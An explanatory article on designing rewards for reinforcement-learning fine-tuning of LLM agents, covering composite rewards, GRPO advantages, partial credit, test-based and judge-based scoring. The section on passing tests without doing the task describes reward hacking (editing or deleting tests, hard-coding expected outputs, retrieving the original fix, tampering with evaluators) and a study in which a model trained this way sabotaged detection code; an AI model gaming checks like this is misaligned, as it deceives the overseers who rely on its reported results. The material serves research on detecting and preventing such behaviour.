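# Reward design for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of LLM agents

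## How a reward changes what an LLM agent does

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result is added to the text the model reads. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a step limit. Companies use agents to fix software bugs, search the web and handle customer requests.

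Many LLM agents get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward design means deciding how to compute the reward, which is the algorithm's only information about which attempts were good. If the reward depends only on whether a test passes, training does not discourage an agent from deleting someone's files while getting the test to pass.

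### One rollout of a coding agent

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a coding agent on bug-fixing tasks with a typical setup. The agent issues shell commands in a container, an isolated copy of a software repository with its own file system. A hidden test, which fails while the bug is present, checks at the end whether the repair worked.

In one possible run, the bug report describes dates that come out with the day and month swapped. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then a command that searches the repository for the date-parsing function. The software around the model stops the text generation, runs the command in the container and appends the output, which lists two files. The model opens one of the files, edits a line and runs the visible tests. One test now fails, so the model edits the line again, reruns the tests and declares the task finished. The training system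 then runs the hidden test on the repository as the agent left it. The test passes, so the attempt scores 1, whereas a failure would have scored 0.

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next output given everything in the context so far. A rollout is the whole attempt, from bug report to final state. In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe describes training as alternating between sampling rollouts with the current policy and updating the policy's weights from them. Each rollout needs its own container, since an agent editing shared files would disturb the others. The update applies only to tokens the model wrote, not to the environment's replies.

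Real rollouts are much longer than the one above. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Often the only feedback on an attempt is a single number at the end.

### Learning from a number

The obvious alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect demonstrations of a good agent doing the job and train the model to reproduce them token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods as changing the probability of pieces of text, with each change multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for every token of every demonstration in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

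Training on a reward has practical advantages over training on demonstrations. A hidden test can score any fix for a bug, including one that no demonstrator thought of, whereas a demonstration shows only one fix. The training text also changes as the model does, because the model generates it. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model as training progressed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later.

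For tool use, *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on another model's reasoning traces copied phrases such as "but wait" without reconsidering anything, and failed to reject a tool that did not fit the request. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement-learning recipe scored 15% higher across several benchmarks than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

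Unlike demonstrations, reward can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. Li and Shi built a file-editing task to show this. Before writing to a protected file, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access; otherwise the write reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on reward alone finished with a success rate of zero, while adding a single demonstration raised success on unseen instances to 100%. Many developers therefore train with demonstrations first and then with reward.

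### The composite reward

Few developers train agents on a bare test result. They usually combine several scores into a composite reward, which in its most common form is a weighted sum over a rollout τ:

$$R(\tau) = w_O\,O(\tau) + w_E\,E(\tau) - \lambda\,V(\tau) + \beta\,C(\tau) + w_F\,F(\tau)$$

The outcome reward *O* measures whether or how far the agent accomplished the task, usually by running something such as the hidden test. The evaluator score *E* is another model's rating of the rollout, for qualities that no test captures. The action penalty subtracts λ for each of the *V* times the agent took a specific forbidden action, such as running a destructive command, whatever the final outcome. Some designs also include a fulfilment credit, which adds a small amount β for each of the *C* times the agent did the compliant thing instead. The format reward *F* checks that the output has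 the required structure, such as a tool call that a program can parse.

Most actual rewards use only some of these terms. Qian and colleagues add a format reward of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3, so their totals run from −3 to 4. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common alternative to adding the terms, in which the reward is the smaller of an accuracy score and a format score. A correct answer in a malformed rollout then gets no reward, whereas a sum would still reward the answer.

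### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy task every attempt may earn it, and on a hard one it may be a rare event worth reinforcing strongly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which Wolfe still called the most common choice in mid-2026, handles this by comparison. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

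$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation run over the group of rollouts for that one task. Suppose four attempts at the date bug earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful rollout lies 0.75 above it and the failures lie 0.25 below. The average squared deviation is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. (Some implementations average over one fewer than the number of rollouts, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Li²SAO*, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

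The update then makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is proportional to the advantage, within a limit on how far one step can move any token's probability. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model's answers become more like those marked correct and less like the others.

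The same arithmetic for every possible result of four pass-or-fail attempts:

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A lone success on a hard task gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy task gets an equally large negative one. The positive advantages add up to 1.73, 2.00 and 1.73 for one, two and three successes in four attempts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, for a simplified version of the update, that the update's size grows with this sum, so the signal is strongest on tasks the policy solves half the time.

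Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, instead trains a second model to estimate the reward still to come at each point in a rollout. It computes advantages from how much better or worse the rollout turns out than that estimate. PPO doesn't need a group of rollouts, but the second model is typically about as large as the policy, and its early estimates can be poor enough to make the updates noisy.

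### Dead groups

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all four rollouts earn the same reward, so every deviation from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, standard implementations set the advantage to zero. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens whenever all attempts fail or all succeed. Such a group provides no learning signal for GRPO, although its rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others.

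Dead groups are common. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) sampled 100 groups of eight rollouts in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Every rollout failed in 25 groups and every rollout succeeded in 14, which left 61 to learn from. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that up to 80% of prompts gave no signal in their tool-calling runs. Many of these were already solved, because once all rollouts for a prompt were correct, they usually stayed correct in the next pass through the data. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chained file operations and found that, with an outcome reward alone, 65% of training iterations were dead because every attempt failed.

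Rollouts with zero advantage waste computing time and also shrink the update. Zhai and Wang point out that trainers usually average the update over all rollouts in a batch, including those with zero advantage, so if half the batch has zero advantage, the update is half as large. Developers can discard groups in which every rollout has zero advantage, choose tasks of medium difficulty or make the outcome reward finer-grained, but each option has a drawback.

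A group of rollouts that all fail can still contain useful information. One agent may have found the faulty function but edited it incorrectly, while another deleted half the repository, and both score 0. *TRCA* (2026) notes that a zero advantage means only that the final outcomes cannot rank the failed rollouts, not that the rollouts behaved alike. Using the information requires a reward that depends on what the agents did along the way.

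### A score for the rollout or a score for the action

Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Zhang observes that if an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible ones afterwards, a final failure penalises them all equally. The reverse case matters more for safety. If an agent wipes a directory it should not have touched and then fixes the bug, every token gets a positive advantage, including those of the deletion command. Over many rollouts, these errors in assigning credit partly average out, because a harmful or useless action appears in failures as well as successes. With 64 turns per rollout and a handful of rollouts per task, that averaging is slow, and it does not protect against harmful actions that have no effect on success.

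A per-action reward applies to the step that earned it. In Li and Shi's method, a rule checks each command as the agent issues it and penalizes only the tokens of commands that violate it, while the outcome reward still applies to the whole rollout. In their tests on the chained file operations, when they combined the same penalties and credits into one total per rollout, the policy needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

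Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, compared three reward schemes for a question-answering agent that searches Wikipedia once and then answers. When they rewarded only the final answer, the trained agent's exact-match rate was 0%, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Adding rewards for the search step and merging them with the final reward into one total raised the rate to 33%. Crediting the search rewards to the search turn instead raised it to 50%.

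The first of those jumps is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the answer-only training had collapsed. The second is more informative because both versions rewarded the same things. However, the per-turn version also normalised the two kinds of reward separately, so the placement of the rewards may not account for the entire gain. The per-turn version also takes a lot of compute, because comparing actions fairly at each turn requires fresh samples from that point, and the number of rollouts multiplies with every turn. A group size of eight over four turns requires 512 rollouts.

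A learned value estimate can also assign credit more finely, since its advantages can differ from token to token even when the only reward comes at the end. Bai and colleagues compared GRPO with a method of this type on mathematics problems. When the model answered in a single response, GRPO was still 1.7 percentage points ahead after 500 steps. When the model could call a Python interpreter along the way, the value-based method trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger gap on software repair, with its method solving 29.8% of tasks against 27.0% for GRPO. That method was used in training the open model GLM-5.2. These margins are modest, and assigning credit more finely does not add anything that the reward left out.

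What a component adds under GRPO depends on how much it varies within a group. If the reward is the outcome *O* plus some other component Φ with weight *w*, then, as Li and Shi write it, the spread of rewards in a group is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + w^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

A format reward that every rollout earns raises each score and the group mean by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the advantages. An action penalty does affect them if it applies to only one rollout in a group of four failures that would otherwise give no training signal. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.5 become advantages of 0.58 for three rollouts and −1.73 for the penalized one, and a penalty of 0.05 would produce the same advantages. Training then reinforces the other three failures merely because they avoided the penalized action.

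Li and Shi studied an 8-billion-parameter agent that solved essentially none of its bug-fixing tasks. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of that rise is behaviour the credits directly rewarded, and the agent still fixed nothing. The outcome reward alone had no effect because a reward component affects training only through the differences it creates between rollouts, and the rollouts being compared never differed in outcome reward.

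## Execution feedback: scoring what the agent accomplished

The outcome reward usually accounts for most of a composite reward. Developers compute it by executing code after the agent finishes or by comparing the agent's output with a stored answer. The check they choose determines which attempts count as successes and how often attempts at the same task get different scores.

### Running tests on a patch

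The standard check for a bug fix is a set of unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds such checks in bulk for Alibaba's Qwen models. The pipeline starts with a merged pull request on GitHub, which is a change that a project accepted, and the issue it resolved. It separates the fix from its tests, returns the repository to its earlier, broken state, and puts the tests into a script that reports pass or fail.

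Before using a script as a reward, the pipeline confirms that it fails on the broken repository and passes on the repaired one. Another agent rewrites any script that fails this check. This removes tests that always pass or cannot run, but the remaining tests can still be wrong for the task as written. The team found issue texts of only a few words, texts that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required the output to reproduce a typo from the original fix. A correct repair can fail such a test, and if another attempt in the group happens to pass, training makes the correct repair less likely.

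To filter out these tasks, the team built an LLM agent that explores each repository and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. They compared its judgments with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The version with the most reference material scored 91% on clarity but 81% on whether the tests matched, because that question requires working out what the tests cover. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two variants of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third.

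The judge also flagged a much larger share of tasks as faulty among those that no attempt had solved than among those that most attempts solved. So some all-fail groups come from bad tests rather than hard bugs, and a more finely graded reward would not fix those.

### Final states, short answers and error messages

Tests work for code, but an agent that handles refunds produces no program to test. τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, instead compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that correct handling would have produced. The agent can take any steps that lead to the right final state. This is a weakness when the steps themselves matter, since an agent that read another customer's records along the way may still leave the correct database.

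Question-answering agents usually get an exact-match reward. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) converts the answer to lower case, strips its punctuation and gives 1 if it equals any accepted answer. This reward is easy to compute but strict, so "the city of Paris" fails where the stored answer is "Paris". *Lucy* (Dao, Vu et al., 2025) trained a small web-search model with a looser rule that only requires the answer to contain the correct string. This allows extra words, but it would also accept an answer that lists five candidate cities, including the right one.

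Lucy's reward also includes a much weaker check, which gives the model credit when a tool returns a valid response instead of an error. Even a search for the wrong person passes this check, because it returns a valid page. Dao and colleagues therefore multiply this and other secondary rewards by correctness, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if every tool call succeeded. Their results do not isolate the tool check's effect.

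Running real checks can be slow. When Li and Shi trained models to prove theorems, the GPU generated a proof step in milliseconds, then sat idle for seconds while a CPU verified it. They found that the GPUs were busy less than 10% of the time, and they recommend running many checkers in parallel for each GPU.

Outcome checks can also fail to reward the right behavior when a task is impossible. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with tools that sometimes failed, and they made some episodes impossible to complete. In those episodes the agent should stop and hand the case to a person, but the benchmark's grader gives no credit for stopping. The team chose not to add a reward for it because agents might learn to give up on solvable tasks. The instruction to stop therefore came from the prompt, and the team does not claim that the reward taught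 agents to stop.

### Comparing a tool call with a reference call

Some rewards that look like execution feedback involve no execution. ToolRL, the tool-use study by Qian and colleagues, is the best-documented case. They trained on 4,000 examples with recorded correct responses, drawn from three public datasets. They split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier turns in the prompt. The model writes one step, and the training code compares its tool calls with the recorded ones without running any tools.

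This makes training inexpensive and repeatable, with no risk to real systems. But the reward measures agreement with one recorded solution, so a call that writes "NYC" where the reference has "New York" loses credit even if the tool would have accepted either.

The correctness score adds up three kinds of agreement. Let $G_1, \dots, G_n$ be the reference calls and $P_j$ the model's call paired with $G_j$. Let $T$ be the set of tool names in the reference calls and $K_j$ the set of parameter names in $G_j$, with $T'$ and $K'_j$ the corresponding sets for the model's calls. Then

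$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap K'_j|}{|K_j \cup K'_j|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

The first term measures overlap in tool names, the second overlap in parameter names, and the third counts parameter values that match exactly. The code tries the possible pairings of calls and keeps the highest total, $R_{\max}$. It then rescales that total to run from −3 to 3:

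$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + n + \sum_j |K_j|$$

Suppose the reference call books a table and has three parameters: the restaurant, the number of people and the time. The highest possible total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

| The model's call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Wrong time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
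| Time left out | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated tool, no shared parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

If one of four attempts gives the wrong time, one omits the time and two call unrelated tools, their advantages are 1.08, 0.91, −1.00 and −1.00. Training moves the model toward the right tool even though no attempt was correct. Under an all-or-nothing rule, all four would get the same score, so their advantages would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) adopted the same formula for tool use in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

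Qian and colleagues tested how much the partial credit matters by making the matching stricter in steps, leaving the rest of the reward as it was. They measured overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

| What earns correctness credit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap in names, plus each correct value | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
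| Exact sets of names, plus each correct value | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| Exact tool names, plus each call with all parameters right | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Only a complete match of all calls | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

Partial credit gave the best result for every model, but its gain over requiring a complete match ranged from 1.6 to 9.5 points. Based on the detailed scores, the two large gains seem to have different causes.

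For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the loss comes from making calls when no tool is relevant. The benchmark includes requests that none of the available tools fits, where the right response is to make no call. The model got 56.44% of these right when trained with partial credit, but only 12.24% when trained with complete matching. Its ability to write calls hardly changed, with accuracy slipping from 77.96% to 76.44% on the standard tests, where the grader compares the structure of the call with a reference.

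The Llama model shows nearly the reverse. Its score on irrelevant tools barely moved, from 62.23% to 61.92%, while its accuracy on the standard call-writing tests fell from 74.38% to 52.00%. That drop fits the usual argument for partial credit, which is that a model that rarely gets a whole call right has too little to learn from. That argument doesn't obviously explain the Qwen result, and it is unclear why stricter matching would make a small model call tools it doesn't need.

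Other changes to the reward also made the small Qwen model worse at holding back from irrelevant tools. Adding a reward for longer reasoning, which is unrelated to matching, cut its score on irrelevant tools to 4.52%, and giving format and correctness equal weight cut it to 16.44%. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so it seems safer to conclude that partial credit helped these models than to treat 9.5 points as the size of the effect.

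### Partial credit for running code

Graded rewards for code are older than LLM agents. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. The penalty depends only on the stage at which the program fails, so a program that passes nine of ten tests earns the same −0.3 as one that passes none.

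*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler scale in a setting closer to today's agents. The model wrote a program, read the results of some public tests and could try again. It received +1 at the end if its final program passed all tests, including hidden ones, and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any reply that contained no valid code. The model read the detailed feedback as text, while the reward stayed close to pass or fail.

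A third option is to reward the fraction of tests passed, as the Shopee LLM Team does for coding tasks. Under GRPO, this provides a learning signal in many groups where no attempt passes every test. If four attempts pass 0, 0, 3 and 5 tests out of 10, pass-or-fail scoring gives them all an advantage of 0, whereas fractional scoring gives advantages of −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. The best attempt, which still fails half the tests, is reinforced almost as strongly as a lone complete success, which gets 1.73 in a group of four.

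Whether that is desirable depends on why the program passed the five tests. It may handle ordinary inputs and fail only on unusual ones, or it may be like a sorting function that returns its input unchanged, which passes every test whose input is already sorted. As with a small penalty, reducing partial credit does not by itself weaken its effect in a group where every attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep partial credit below the reward for success. For a rollout τ in which the agent performed $m$ of the $n$ required actions, their reward is

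$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} e(\tau)\,p(\tau) & \text{if the agent completed the task} \\ 0.3\,\dfrac{m}{n}\,p(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The efficiency factor $e$ is 1 for rollouts of up to 12 steps, then falls by 0.02 per additional step to a minimum of 0.3. The factor $p$ is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 for some repetition and to 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times. At equal levels of repetition, a failed rollout can score no higher than a very long successful one. This matters in mixed groups, where partial credit could otherwise rival the reward for completing the task.

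Without the partial-credit term, 38% of the training tasks had no variance in reward. That figure measures how much signal the term added, not how much the agent learned from it. The term also counts matches against a list of required actions, so it reintroduces some of the reference comparison into a reward that otherwise depends on the final result.

### Progress the agent can reach

Partial credit creates differences in reward only if some attempts get further than others. Li and Shi checked this for software repair before doing any training. They considered rewarding the agent for the fraction of failing tests it made pass on 48 SWE-bench tasks whose fix involved a single file. In two-thirds of the tasks, only one test was failing, so the fraction could only be 0 or 1 and partial credit was the same as pass or fail.

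On the remaining third of the tasks, all 156 rollouts sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero. These tasks offered partial credit, but it would have given the model nothing to learn from because no rollout earned any.

The zeros reflect that model's weakness more than the nature of software repair. The Qwen Team report that one of their internal models passed the tests in 60% of its training rollouts on similar tasks, and a stronger model of this kind may well produce partial fixes. The finding about single failing tests still applies to stronger models, because it is a property of the tasks. A developer can detect either problem in advance by sampling only a few dozen rollouts from the untrained model and checking whether the proposed score varies within groups.

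Theorem proving gave the opposite result. Li and Shi trained models on algebra problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean also tracks how many goals remain to be proved. On one theorem the count fell from three to zero, one goal at a time. The reward added a small credit for each drop, so an attempt that proved two of the three goals scored higher than one that proved none.

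With this progress credit, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 0.9 after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 when only complete proofs counted. Each average comes from up to five runs, and the difference is several times the variation between runs. Training also collapsed in one of the five runs that counted only complete proofs, but in none of the runs with progress credit.

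A 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 iterations with progress credit and 8.5 without, but the second figure covers only two of the five outcome-only runs, because the other three diverged. A more cautious optimizer (the procedure that turns advantages into weight changes) prevented the divergence but took 19.2 iterations. Nearly all the runs that didn't diverge eventually proved almost everything, so progress credit made learning faster and more reliable without raising the final level.

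The paper's early pilot also shows how smaller studies can mislead. With one run per method, progress credit appeared to make training 2.4 times faster. When the researchers repeated the identical set-up, it appeared to make training slower.

Progress credit helps by reducing dead updates. In Li and Shi's experiment on the chained file operations, where the untrained model completes all four stages about 8% of the time, 65% of iterations were dead under the outcome reward alone. Discarding uniform groups and sampling new ones lowered that figure only to 54% and required 5.6 times as many rollouts. Progress credit lowered it to 8% with no extra sampling, but it was combined with small penalties for breaking rules, such as overwriting a file without reading it, so the drop reflects both.

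Resampling does poorly here because it searches for a rare success among many failures, whereas progress credit lets the agent learn from the failures. But the credit has to reflect progress on the task. Li and Shi found that credits for generally good habits, such as reading before writing, could hold the agent back once it had mastered the task, because it kept collecting them instead of finishing. Credit for goals proved or tests passed did not have this problem, since the agent can earn it only by getting closer to finishing.

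### Paying for good searches

Search agents raise a similar issue, because a good answer depends on finding the right page first. Wang and colleagues examined a 3-billion-parameter agent trained only with an exact-match reward and found that 23% of its rollouts contained a faulty search. In those rollouts, the agent answered from memory without searching, sent the same query twice or wrote a malformed query. It answered 20% of questions correctly in those rollouts and 52% in the others. Harder questions may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both the faulty searches and the wrong answers.

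Their remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the agent earns 1 if any page it retrieved contains an accepted answer, whatever it then says to the user. In the second, only the exact-match reward counts. They compared this with several variations, averaging accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Training reward for the 3B agent | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.336 |
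| Retrieval success, then exact match | 0.363 |
| Retrieval success minus a penalty for faulty searches, then exact match | 0.347 |
| Share of retrieved pages containing the answer, then exact match | 0.354 |
| Retrieval success and exact match mixed equally throughout | 0.350 |

The simplest search reward did best. The penalty version subtracted 0.2 whenever a rollout contained a faulty search. After the first stage, 5% of rollouts contained one, compared with 15% without the penalty. But from about step 40 the penalized agent fell behind in finding the answer, and its final accuracy was lower on six of the seven benchmarks and equal on the other. This may be because the agent became careful about queries while it still needed to experiment with them.

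The main improvement in the average, from 0.336 to 0.363, was uneven across datasets. About 60% of it came from Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions on which accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.347. On Natural Questions, one of the two datasets used for training, the agent trained on exact match alone scored higher, at 0.397 against 0.375. Wang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 0.396 to 0.418.

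The timing of the switch to the second stage matters a great deal. When the first stage continued past about 50 steps, retrieval kept improving but answer accuracy dropped sharply. The search reward gives no credit for answers, so the agent had no incentive to keep answering well. Starting the second stage after this drop made training slower and less stable. In the successful runs, faulty searches fell further during the second stage, from 15% to 7%, even though the reward now depended only on the final answer. The exact-match reward can evidently improve searching if the agent already searches reasonably well when the second stage begins.

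### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent trained to pass tests may learn to pass them without fixing the bug. It can edit or delete the tests, write code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected values, or exit the program early with a success code. It can also look for the original fix, which may still be in the repository's history or online. These are all forms of reward hacking, and GRPO reinforces them just as it would a real repair.

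Reward hacking is hard to measure because a hacked pass and an honest one get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Frontier models cheated frequently on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) found that nearly every model tested still tried to recover the original fix on hard tasks, even in a sandbox with no network and no trace of the fix.

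These studies test finished models. The Qwen Team instead used an automated review to examine each agent's commands and edits in rollouts from training. They had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off network access where the task did not need it.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
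| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Rollouts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which suggests that the protections mostly held. But agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate even if the tampering sometimes worked. For training, the relevant comparison is between attempts at the same task, which these overall averages do not show. Retrieving the solution is the clearest danger, because rollouts that did so had a pass rate 12 points above average and so probably earned positive advantages.

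In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined how learning such tricks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They told a model about ways to cheat, through its prompt or extra training documents, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became willing to cooperate with malicious users, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but gives little evidence of how often an uninformed model would discover it.

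One of their remedies was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them, but most of its bad behaviour outside the coding tasks disappeared. This remedy does not make the outcome reward any more accurate.

Developers can make the reward harder to cheat by restoring the original test files before grading and running them where the agent has no write access. They can also use a second, stricter evaluator only for auditing, without including it in the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this setup to study hacking, training models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a deliberately leaky evaluator while a strict one checks the same programs. If the pass rate rises on the leaky evaluator but not on the strict one, the model is learning to exploit the leak.

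The Qwen Team combined their task-quality judge with a monitor for suspicious behaviour during the rollout. Across three variants of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The comparison covers the judge and the monitor together, so it doesn't show how much the monitor achieved alone. The total pass rate, including hacked solutions, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the outcome reward would have concluded that the defences had made the agent worse.

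## Evaluator scores: using a model's judgement as reward

Much of what an agent produces, such as an incident report or an explanation of why it stopped, cannot be run as code and can be good or bad in ways that no test or stored answer measures. Developers have a second model, the evaluator, score this work. They also add an evaluator when an existing check gives every rollout in a group the same result, because a finer score may still distinguish the rollouts.

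The evaluator can be a judge, which is a general-purpose LLM with written scoring instructions, or a reward model, which developers train to output a score directly. The usual training data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. If the model gives the better response a score of $r_c$ and the worse one $r_r$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

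A gap of 2 points therefore means the model predicts that the higher-scoring response is better with probability 0.88. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score of 5 has no fixed meaning. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because it subtracts the group's mean from each score.

### From a rollout to a number

A developer who uses a judge must first decide how much of the rollout it reads. Scoring only the final answer takes little compute, but the judge then can't check whether the agent ran the tests its answer mentions. A judge that reads the whole rollout can compare such statements with the environment's replies, but it may have to read 100,000 tokens per attempt.

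The next decision is what to ask the judge. With a rating prompt, the judge gives a number on a scale, ideally one with a description of each level. A rubric splits the question into items, such as whether a report lists only operations that succeeded. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two attempts, which avoids the need for a stable scale.

Code then converts the judge's reply into a reward. It can rescale a rating to run from 0 to 1, calculate the share of rubric items that the rollout satisfies, or give 1 for winning a comparison and 0 for losing it. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses two judges to train models that analyse a mathematics problem before planning a solution. One rates the reasoning behind a wrong answer, and a fixed mapping turns the rating into partial credit below the reward for a correct answer. The other rates only whether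 the plan follows from the analysis, so a strong plan that ignores the analysis gets a low score.

### A composite with eight rules and one judge

An agent drifts when it stops pursuing the user's task, for example because an email it read contained a malicious instruction. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to respond after drift has happened. The small model works backwards through the agent's steps. For each step, it judges whether the step was off-task, lists what it changed, names the applications involved and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones. It then either rolls back the agent's message history or calls in a human. Every reply contains a block of reasoning and an answer in JSON.

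Nine components, each between 0 and 1, make up the reward:

| Component | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Tag count | The four expected tags, with little text after the last one |
| Strict layout | Exact order and spacing of the tags |
| Loose layout | Both pairs of tags in the right order |
| Reasoning length | A short block of reasoning |
| Total length | A short reply overall |
| Valid JSON | An answer that a program can parse |
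| Expected keys | The right field names for the job, with partial credit for overlap |
| Allowed values | Sensible entries, such as Y or N for a verdict |
| Judge | Content that is specific, grounded in the prompt and right for the job |

The reward is a weighted sum. The paper gives the judge a weight of 1.0 and doesn't list the other eight weights.

The judge is a 14-billion-parameter model whose weights stay fixed during training. It reads the original prompt, a short rubric for the job and the small model's reply. It gives 1.0 to a reply that is concrete, grounded and correct, 0.5 to one that is generic but not wrong, and 0 to one that is empty, invented or contradictory. It is instructed to ignore formatting, which the rules already cover.

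Suppose four replies correctly mark a step as off-task and pass every rule. One explains that the step sent a payment although the user had asked for a playlist, and the others only say that the step doesn't fit the task. Because the rules give all four the same score, the judge's scores alone determine the update. If the judge gives 1.0 to the first reply and 0.5 to each of the others, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58.

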